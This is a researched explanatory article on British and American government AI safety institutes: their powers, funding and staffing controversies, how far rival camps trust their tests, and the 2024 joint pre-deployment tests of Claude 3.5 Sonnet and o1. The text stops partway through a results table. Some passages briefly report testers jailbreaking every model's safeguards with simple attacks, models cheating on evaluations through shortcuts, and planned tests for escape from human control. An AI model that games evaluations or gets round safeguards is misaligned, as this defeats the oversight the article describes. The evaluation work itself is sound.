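# Government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, and whether rival camps on AI risk trust their tests

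## What the two institutes do, and when a rival camp would believe them

Since 2023, Britain and the United States have each had a small government body that tests the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Much of their work is pre-deployment testing, which evaluates a model before its developer releases it. Staff try to find out whether the model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether the developer's protections against misuse work. The two bodies jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but by 2026 they had diverged widely. People who disagree about the dangers of AI also disagree about whose interests these bodies serve, and so about how much to trust their findings.

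Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up that department and assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It cannot block the release of an AI system. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers told Parliament that the institute was "not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions and would not declare any system "safe". Three years later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's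 *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models and halt their deployment among ten gaps in British AI safety policy.

The institute therefore relies on companies choosing to show it new models early. They often do. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute already received recent models before release from developers including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that this access rests on goodwill, and that in September 2026 the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. In October ministers proposed a clause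 in a cyber security bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Meanwhile, Narayan could only appeal to developers, telling them, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," as quoted in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

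The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration created it after a 2023 executive order on AI (NIST, 2024). NIST describes companies' participation in the centre's pre-deployment tests as voluntary, and none of the tasks listed in its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* involves approving or stopping a release. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public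 had not yet seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model could do if used by someone who wanted to cause serious harm. The tester usually picks a harmless task that requires the same skill, such as breaking into a simulated computer network or finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The model tries, often many times, and the tester counts the successes. Another design measures uplift, which is how much difference a model makes to what a person can do. Researchers divide volunteers at random, give one group the model and the other ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare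 how far each group gets. Methods for measuring uplift are still new. The US body published a first draft of guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November 2026, with comments open until February.

Safeguards are the measures that make a released model refuse or block harmful requests. Testers leave them switched on and try to get past them, for instance with disguised wording or a false pretext. UK AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*. Finding a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round a model's safety rules, had taken its testers minutes on earlier systems but took longer on newer ones.

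The same model can show dangerous capabilities in one kind of test and strong safeguards in the other. NIST explains that developers often give the US body versions with the safeguards reduced or removed for capability tests. Such a version may walk a tester through an attack that the public version would refuse to discuss, so a finding of dangerous capability does not show that the product on sale is dangerous. A model with strong safeguards can still be dangerous, because someone may steal it or find a new jailbreak. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download it and remove the safeguards.

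Test results also depend on elicitation, the evaluator's use of tools, prompts and time to draw out the most a model can do. Breaking into the simulated network under fair conditions proves that a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have written unclear instructions, allowed too few attempts or left out software that a determined attacker would have added in an afternoon. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged this difficulty from the start. It listed evaluators' underestimation of systems as a research problem for the new institute, and conceded that evaluations might not reveal the limits of a system's capabilities.

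Positive results can mislead too. A model may cheat by finding a shortcut to the answer, a problem the US body has described in a research post. A simulated network may also lack the alert defenders of a real one. Positive results therefore need close examination, but one sound success still shows that a capability exists, whereas no number of failures can rule out that a better attempt would have worked. In early 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Until they do, evaluations will depend heavily on the tester's judgement, which gives readers who doubt the tester much to question.

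### Four camps and their fears

Optimists think severe AI risk is unlikely or manageable, and they fear that alarm will slow a technology from which they expect great benefits. They worry that an evaluator will raise false alarms by recruiting people who already expect catastrophe, building tests around the scenarios those people find frightening, and presenting success in a contrived exercise as a threat to the public. People who doubt the worst scenarios can still want the government to test. According to SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, a House of Lords committee in 2024 called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the committee declined to rule out catastrophe, and it wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

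Pessimists hold that advanced AI may well cause catastrophe, including human extinction, and they worry most about false reassurance. A hurried team might run only the tests it has time for and find nothing, and the developer could then go ahead with what looks like government approval. They also worry that, because access is voluntary, a company can withhold the model that would have looked worst. ControlAI, a British campaign group, has proposed turning UK AISI into an independent regulator with the authority to enforce safety standards on frontier models.

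Present-harms critics believe that bias, surveillance, labour abuses and corporate power matter more than speculative catastrophe. They fear that evaluators will test for the wrong things, however accurately. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of civil rights and civil society groups praised NIST's attempt at rigour but reminded the agency that evaluation standards "define what gets measured". This camp has a concrete grievance against the British institute, whose founding plan included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. In February 2025 ministers announced in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, objected to a different part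 of the announcement, a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw this as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier AI in defence, where it thinks the systems' own vulnerabilities endanger national security.

Security hawks judge AI mainly by its effect on military power, cyber defence and rivalry with China. Two of their fears are that a tester will burden companies at home while foreign competitors carry on, and that a tester without secret knowledge will fail to recognise a real weapons risk. British ministers have appealed to both concerns. They argued in 2023 that only governments could run national security evaluations, because the work requires very sensitive information, and a later statement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called on democracies to rally together and keep their lead in AI. CAISI's tasks, as NIST lists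 them, also seem to suit this camp. They include searching adversaries' systems for backdoors and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

Many people belong to more than one camp. A retired intelligence officer, for example, may fear both human extinction and China, and may want different things from a testing body at different times.

### Independent of whom?

Critics of all four kinds accuse evaluators of capture, meaning that a public body serves an outside group or a political interest instead of its stated purpose. They often differ on who they think has captured the evaluators, so it helps to consider separately whether an evaluator is independent of the companies it tests, of an intellectual community, and of its political superiors.

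When the British government founded its institute, it promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". Both institutes are publicly funded, which gives them some independence, but they still get the models from the companies. A tester who writes a harsh report has reason to wonder whether the next model will arrive on time. Some of the British institute's leaders have also worked at these companies. As of mid-2026, the AI Security Institute listed a chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, and a chief scientist and a research director who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Readers will disagree about whether these careers show expertise or old loyalties, and the list of names can't settle it.

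An intellectual community is a loose group of people who read the same papers, hire one another's students and share a view of where AI is going. A researcher can belong to one without owning shares in any AI company. UK AISI's advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe from AI. The board also includes members from national security, and the institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. People who are optimistic about AI will notice Bengio's role, while critics focused on AI's present harms may be more bothered by the connection to GCHQ.

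The institutes' political superiors decide their budgets and appointments, and often what the public gets to read. Leung is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, which gives the British institute a hearing at the top of government but ties one of its leaders to the Prime Minister. In Washington, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted by ABC News feared that this could lead to altered or muted findings. Others thought that being closer to the President might bring the centre more prominence and money.

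An institute can be independent in one of these ways but not another, and reducing one dependence may leave the others unchanged or make them worse. A legal right to inspect models, of the kind the Commons committee found missing, would free UK AISI from relying on the companies' goodwill, but it would not protect the institute from a minister who dislikes a result. Refusing to hire from AI companies would leave an institute more reliant on universities and campaigning non-profits, where particular views of AI risk may be common. The camps also rank these dependencies differently. Optimists object most to ties to people who expect disaster, and pessimists to ties to companies and to politicians who want growth. Present-harms critics tend to distrust the security agencies as well as the companies, while many hawks would see close ties to those agencies as a qualification.

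### How much a report can change a mind

Some simple arithmetic shows what such suspicions cost. All the numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

An optimist might think that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that the institute would raise an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the optimist would expect 100 to be dangerous and 900 to be harmless, which would lead to 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. Half of all alarms would be correct, so hearing one would raise the optimist's estimate of the danger from 10% to 50%.

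If the same optimist thinks the institute is biased and expects it to raise an alarm over 60% of the harmless models, there will be 540 false alarms alongside the 90 correct ones. Only 90 in 630 alarms are then right, so an alarm raises the optimist's belief that a model is dangerous to about 14%. The optimist learns little from the alarm because the institute would probably have raised it anyway. The optimist need not think the testers incompetent, since on this view they still catch nine dangerous models in ten.

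By Bayes' theorem, the new odds that the model is dangerous are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the alarm if the model is dangerous divided by the chance if it is harmless. For the trusted institute, the ratio is 90 to 10, or 9, so odds of 1 to 9 become even. For the distrusted one, it is 90 to 60, or 1.5, so the same odds become 1 to 6.

A pessimist who starts at 90% expects 900 of 1,000 models to be dangerous. A trusted institute wrongly reassures the public about 10% of those, which is 90 models, and rightly reassures it about 90 of the 100 harmless ones. A reassuring report therefore lowers the pessimist's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 90% to 50%. If the pessimist believes the institute would reassure the public about 60% of dangerous models, whether to please companies or a minister, there are 540 false reassurances against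 the same 90 true ones, and the estimate falls only to about 86%.

Weak elicitation has much the same effect, even when the testers are honest. If they catch only half of the dangerous models, they wrongly clear 450 of the pessimist's 900, and a clean report moves the pessimist only from 90% to about 83%. An alarm from the same testers would still move the optimist from 10% to about 36%, provided they rarely raise false alarms. These figures illustrate the earlier asymmetry between positive and negative results. A pessimist can therefore discount a reassuring report without doubting the testers' honesty.

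Suspecting an institute of bias weakens only the reports that fit that bias. An optimist might consider the institute too friendly to industry, and expect it to reassure the public about 60% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones. If this institute raises an alarm, the optimist's belief that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to about 31%, more than double what the supposedly alarmist institute could achieve, because a warning is more persuasive from a body that seemed unlikely to give one. A reputation for closeness to the companies could therefore help an institute win over optimists, though it would also lead pessimists to dismiss its reassurances.

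Real reports contain scores on many tasks, with caveats, rather than a single alarm or all-clear, and two readers may disagree about which scores are alarming. Present-harms critics object to something more basic, the word "dangerous". If it means "able to help build a weapon", even a flawless test would not show whether the model discriminates against job applicants.

Nobody can look up the institutes' error rates either. A model that an institute wrongly cleared may never cause a visible disaster, and one that it wrongly flagged may go on sale with stronger safeguards, so that the mistake looks like a success. People therefore estimate the rates from who works at the institute and where they came from, who reads its findings first, and whether it has ever published something its sponsors would have preferred to keep quiet.

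## 2023 to mid-2024: founding, hiring and the charge of ties to safety advocates

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a different purpose. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023. Foundation models are AI systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that can do many kinds of task because they were trained on huge amounts of data. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would build "sovereign" national capabilities, spread AI through the economy and start pilots in public services within six months. Ministers also promised work on safety, which they presented mainly as a way to give businesses and the public the confidence to adopt AI.

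Safety became the taskforce's priority over the summer. In June ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair and said that the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Parliament that the new name reflected its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that evaluations had to come from a "neutral third party", because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

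Sunak launched UK AISI as the taskforce's permanent successor on 2 November 2023, the last day of the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its first task, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to prepare tests for the powerful models that ministers expected the following year. The institute only tested AI and researched its safety, although the original plan, a little over six months earlier, had been to build and adopt AI. The taskforce's researchers, chair and advisers moved to the institute, while its work on finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities stayed in the department.

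The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The department expected early tests to cover misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control. Ministers acknowledged that people disagreed sharply about whether some of these risks existed, and hoped the institute would make the debate less speculative.

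The American announcement came a day earlier, while Vice President Kamala Harris was visiting Britain for the summit. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), US AISI would develop guidelines, tools and benchmarks to put NIST's existing framework for managing AI risks into practice. The US Department of Commerce (2023) also listed standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and testing environments where researchers could study emerging risks and "known impacts". These were tasks for a standards agency, whereas the British plan read more like one for a research laboratory. The American body also had much less money. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, did not announce the funding to set it up, of up to $10 million, until March 2024.

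### Who the British hired

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. The taskforce measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of such experience, which rose from 3 in June to 50 in September and 150 by the end of October. By May 2024 UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers.

Three of the seven people on the first advisory board came from national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. Another member was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and another, Matt Clifford, had co-founded a company that invests in people starting technology firms. The other two, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were AI researchers. Christiano works on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. He had run an alignment team at OpenAI before co-founding the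 Alignment Research Center (ARC).

The early staff came from a similar mix of places. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept a post at Oxford. Other researchers had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, or two non-profits that study the dangers of advanced AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October. In February 2024, Hogarth announced two more research directors (*AI Safety Institute*, 2024). They were Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who would lead the work on AI's effects on society.

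The taskforce's outside partners connected it more closely to people worried about extinction. The six it named in September 2023 included Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, the testing arm of Christiano's organisation. The other three were RAND, a large American think tank; Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm; and the Collective Intelligence Project, which was to help design tests of AI's social effects. An adviser to the taskforce had therefore co-founded an organisation it was working with. That is a documented conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, whatever effect it had, and the government said its normal rules on such conflicts applied.

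UK AISI lost both a researcher known for warning about future catastrophe and one known for studying present harms. David Krueger, a Cambridge alignment researcher who had helped to plan the research programme, returned to academia and to advocacy on AI safety. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms whom the taskforce had announced in October as a research director, did not take up the post. Hogarth said this was partly so that Chowdhury could concentrate on other projects.

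### Open Philanthropy and its critics

Several of these people had links to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many members have concluded that preventing human extinction, including extinction caused by AI, deserves far more money and effort than it gets. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was a major funder of this work. By late 2023 the movement's reputation was damaged because its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, was on trial for fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

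Two days before the Bletchley summit, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported what The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, had found about the taskforce's members. The Citizens found that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies and that Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. It also found that when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano worked at OpenAI and shared a home with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Other findings concerned ties to companies. Google had given about $10 million to Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and two co-founders of DeepMind had invested in Clifford's company.

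The Citizens concluded that the taskforce risked "being unduly influenced by private interests" and might neglect the public's safety. Its evidence was a list of grants, jobs and personal connections. The only decision it criticised was the Prime Minister's choice to concentrate on frontier AI at the expense of harms that existing systems already caused.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fellows worked in Senate offices, on congressional committees, in the departments of defence, homeland security and state, and at think tanks. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay government staff this way. The article appeared before US AISI existed, so it could not show who worked there, but it shaped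 what critics expected of the new institute.

One of those critics, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Raji also expected it to lead to a licensing system that only the biggest AI companies could afford. Another, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, considered it a conflict of interest for people funded by Open Philanthropy to help write AI laws, because Open Philanthropy had financial and personal links to OpenAI and Anthropic.

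Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. But Politico had found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also promised "ideological diversity". The document weakens Zwetsloot's denial but doesn't show that a fellow changed a policy. Some retellings went further than the evidence. In a Fortune newsletter, Lazzaro (2023) described the influence as covert, although Horizon had published details of its fellows on its website.

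The suspicion outlasted the Biden administration. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, claimed that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. In September 2026 leading figures in the administration were again attacking effective altruism, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) noted that critics called those attacks a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. But the movement has also had allies on the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* observed that effective altruists and national security hawks tend to agree on restricting exports of technology that could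 help China's military use AI.

### Congress asks about RAND

On 14 December 2023, six weeks after the White House announced US AISI, six leading members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, to complain about how NIST was setting it up. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, lists the signatories. The members praised NIST's work on AI, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), but worried that the institute would pay outside organisations whose research might not be open to scrutiny.

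Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that, according to a committee spokesperson, NIST staff had described plans on 2 November to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition or public notice. NIST then did not mention the plans at a public meeting about the institute on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The lawmakers also criticised the field that NIST was about to fund, writing that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

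The lawmakers did not name the groups. Politico identified one of them as RAND, citing two anonymous people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company. The committee would neither confirm nor deny this, and RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership. But the lawmakers had cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons in a footnote as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

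RAND was a natural target because it had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, was also prominent among effective altruists and sat on a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. RAND told Politico in October that its rules prevented any funder from influencing its findings. NIST said in December that it was looking at ways to hold a competition and had not made a decision.

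The letter is good evidence that members of both parties disliked NIST's secrecy about the grants and doubted the quality of some AI safety research, but much weaker evidence that effective altruists were taking over the institute. That claim came from Politico's anonymous sources, one of whom worked for a company with its own stake in AI policy. The House Science Committee had a Horizon fellow working on AI when Politico published its October article. One fellow does not represent a committee, but the episode suggests that accepting staff funded by Open Philanthropy did not stop an office from criticising research the foundation supported.

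### Paul Christiano goes to NIST

In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign because Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was expected to give Christiano a senior post at US AISI. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism, and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future of humanity should take priority, could damage the institute's objectivity. One source also claimed that officials had rushed the hiring through.

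VentureBeat based its story of a revolt on "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation, and did not say whether they worked at NIST. Raimondo appointed Christiano the following month. Ars Technica then looked for public statements from NIST employees who were thinking of leaving and found none, and the Commerce Department declined to discuss its staffing. This does not disprove the story, since employees rarely object to a new colleague in public. But the claim of a revolt rests on those anonymous sources, and nobody has publicly connected a resignation to the appointment.

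Some coverage also exaggerated Christiano's power. Slashdot ran the headline *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, but Christiano joined the leadership team under the director, Elizabeth Kelly.

The department defended the choice by citing Christiano's experience. Its announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, credited him with pioneering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He had also started one of the first independent efforts to evaluate frontier models. Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, told VentureBeat that President Biden had asked the institute, in his executive order on AI, to examine chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for that work.

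Kaushik still sympathised with the scientists. NIST had built its reputation on carefully measuring things that exist, and the government was now asking it to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". Kaushik thought it would be a shame if one appointment drove away some of the agency's best people. This concern would have applied to almost anyone Raimondo chose to run the tests, whether or not that person was an effective altruist.

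The appeal to the executive order is also open to challenge, because senior people at RAND had given extensive input to the order, according to Politico's December report. A critic could therefore say that effective altruists had helped define the job and then supplied the candidate. But ministers in London had asked for similar tests, with advice from British intelligence agencies, and many people outside effective altruism worry about biological weapons. The record doesn't show how much of the American order RAND's staff wrote, or which parts would have been different without them.

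### The shortage of experts

The main defence of these appointments in both countries was that few other people could do the work. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its hardest challenge was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government, because it could not match their pay. People who had spent years thinking about catastrophic risk had an unusual reason to accept a civil service salary. Politico found that both supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy's network attributed its growth largely to Washington's lack of technical staff.

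This explains why the institutes hired from the safety community, but their staff may still share an outlook. If most people who can test a model for dangerous capabilities learned how because they feared those capabilities, a government that hires for the skill will also get many people with that fear. Adding specialists from other fields might reduce the problem. Britain did this by putting security officials on the advisory board, including a cybersecurity firm among its partners and putting a neuroscientist in charge of research on society.

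In October 2023, Politico wrote that researchers with ties to effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The published list of advisers and recruits suggests that this is too strong a description of the institute. However, people's former employers don't reliably indicate their beliefs, and a researcher from Oxford or DeepMind may also be an effective altruist.

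Some well-known optimists were prepared to wait for results. In Hogarth's February 2024 report, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who has often dismissed fears of AI catastrophe, welcomed UK AISI. He hoped it would bring "hard data" to a field "rife with wild speculations". The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also praised the institute, which probably reassured optimists more than it did people worried about the companies' influence.

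### The first results, and what they left out

A test can be sound even if its author has strange beliefs, provided that other people can inspect how it works. The UK AI Safety Institute allowed some inspection by publishing an outline of its methods, including its uplift studies. In May 2024 it also released Inspect, the software it used to run its tests, for anyone to use (AI Safety Institute, *Fourth progress report*, 2024).

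The AI Safety Institute published its first test results the same month, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It had tested five models that were already in public use. On more than 600 chemistry and biology questions that experts had written for the test, most of the models did about as well as people with doctorates or relevant work experience. In the hacking exercises, the best models solved more than half of the problems meant for high-school students but made little progress on those meant for university students. No model completed any of the longer software tasks, which might take a human expert between four and 20 hours.

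The safeguards did worst. The testers used simple attacks to get every model they attacked to comply with almost every harmful question at least once in five tries. They found that the attacks caused no substantial drop in the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects.

The testers reported the models' failures at hacking and long tasks, which they could have left out if they had wanted to frighten ministers. They could have reassured people by giving the models poor tools, but they compared their setup with others on a public benchmark, where it scored 25% against 32% for the best. They also wrote ten new hacking problems to check that the models had not simply memorised published answers, and got similar results.

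The results were still open to question. The comparison with human experts relied on only two people for basic biology and three for advanced chemistry. An AI model graded many of the answers, and on partly correct ones it agreed with human graders less often than they agreed with each other. UK AISI also labelled the five models by colour instead of naming them, so outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same systems and compare scores. And answering biology questions, even at PhD level, is a long way from making a weapon. The institute acknowledged this, describing those tests as focused on "knowledge retrieval" and planning harder ones.

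None of these weaknesses points clearly towards alarm or reassurance. The Citizens, Politico and VentureBeat documented relationships that might bias future work, but they did not identify a finding that an evaluator's beliefs had distorted. They could hardly have done so, because they published before UK AISI released any results, and US AISI did not sign its first agreements to test companies' models until August 2024.

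The critics had a better case about what the institute chose to test. The founding plan had promised tests for bias, but the May 2024 results covered only hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous tasks and safeguards. The institute described these results as a selection, and Summerfield had taken charge of research on social effects only three months earlier. Chowdhury had anticipated this kind of problem in December 2023, telling Politico in comments on the House letter that people were trying to define AI governance by deciding what was "the most important thing to measure".

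## Late 2024: the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1

UK AISI's first published results covered only models already in public use, although ministers had promised tests before release. In 2024 people disagreed about whether developers were handing over new models early enough to be tested before release, and even about whether developers had promised to do so.

### What the companies had promised

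In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic went to Downing Street to discuss AI with Prime Minister Sunak (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). At the end of the Bletchley summit that November, Sunak announced "a landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models together before release (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). He also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models".

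The written statement was much vaguer. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten companies attended the session, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They and the governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and agreed that testing should happen before and after deployment. But the statement listed plans only for governments, and did not oblige any company to give anyone a model. In its press release, the UK government presented the outcome as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies.

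In spring 2024 reports circulated that some developers had not let UK AISI test their models before release. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the issue in May. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, it said the next government should name any developer that had refused and publish the developer's reasons. The committee regarded a refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement. Its chair, Greg Clark, said developers had agreed at the summit to submit new models to the institute. His account matches Sunak's speech better than the written statement, which a company could have followed fully without sharing its models.

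The evidence that developers had refused access was thin. The committee referred only to "suggestions" that the institute lacked access, and its announcement named no company. UK AISI had reported in February that it had begun pre-deployment testing (UK AI Safety Institute, third progress report). Both accounts could be true if some developers cooperated and others didn't. Research Professional News reported that the MPs called the lack of access a "major concern" but praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team.

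In June, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. But *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the institute's access seemed limited. It contrasted Anthropic with DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Testers who can't do this may mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it.

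### The agreements of August 2024

The American institute, US AISI, got its access through separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it announced on 29 August 2024. Britain and the United States had agreed in April to develop safety tests together, and Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* described a partnership covering research, evaluations and guidance.

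NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* set out the main terms. US AISI would receive major new models before and after their public release, work with OpenAI and Anthropic on ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with UK AISI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* described the memoranda as not legally binding.

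The memoranda do not appear to be public. NIST's announcement omitted how long before release the testers would receive a model, what made a model "major", whether the company would switch off its safeguards for them, and whether the company could object to a report before publication. These details strongly affect how much a result can be trusted. The Trump administration renegotiated the agreements in 2026.

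Both companies welcomed the arrangement. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, called outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", as TechRepublic reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it important for such testing to happen "at the national level", according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) mentioned that California was then considering a contested AI safety bill. A critic could suspect the companies of preferring a voluntary federal test to a binding state law, but Altman's remark would also fit a reasonable preference for one competent national tester over many state ones.

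### How the institutes ran the tests

The institutes first used this arrangement together on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and then on o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. They shared their initial findings with each developer before release, but published their report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) on 19 November, four weeks after its release, and their report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) on 18 December, 13 days after its release. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), its safety document for the launch, mentioned the government tests but left out their results.

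In most of the tests, the model worked as an agent, a program that takes a series of steps towards a goal. The testers' software gave the model a task and a list of tools, ran each command the model proposed, showed it the result and repeated this until the model finished or ran out of steps. The tools usually included a command line, the Python programming language and a file editor. Before the real tests, staff ran the agent on separate practice tasks and fixed problems that limited its performance.

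The testers compared each model with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and the June version of Sonnet, all already on the market. The December report added the upgraded Sonnet, also on the market by then. The testers reported uncertainty as one standard error, which mainly reflects how much a score might change with a different selection of tasks. It does not account for the higher scores a better-designed agent might have achieved.

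The table gives the main scores from the two reports. "Best rival" means the highest-scoring comparison model. Where a report gives two conflicting figures for the same score, the table shows both.

| Test | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
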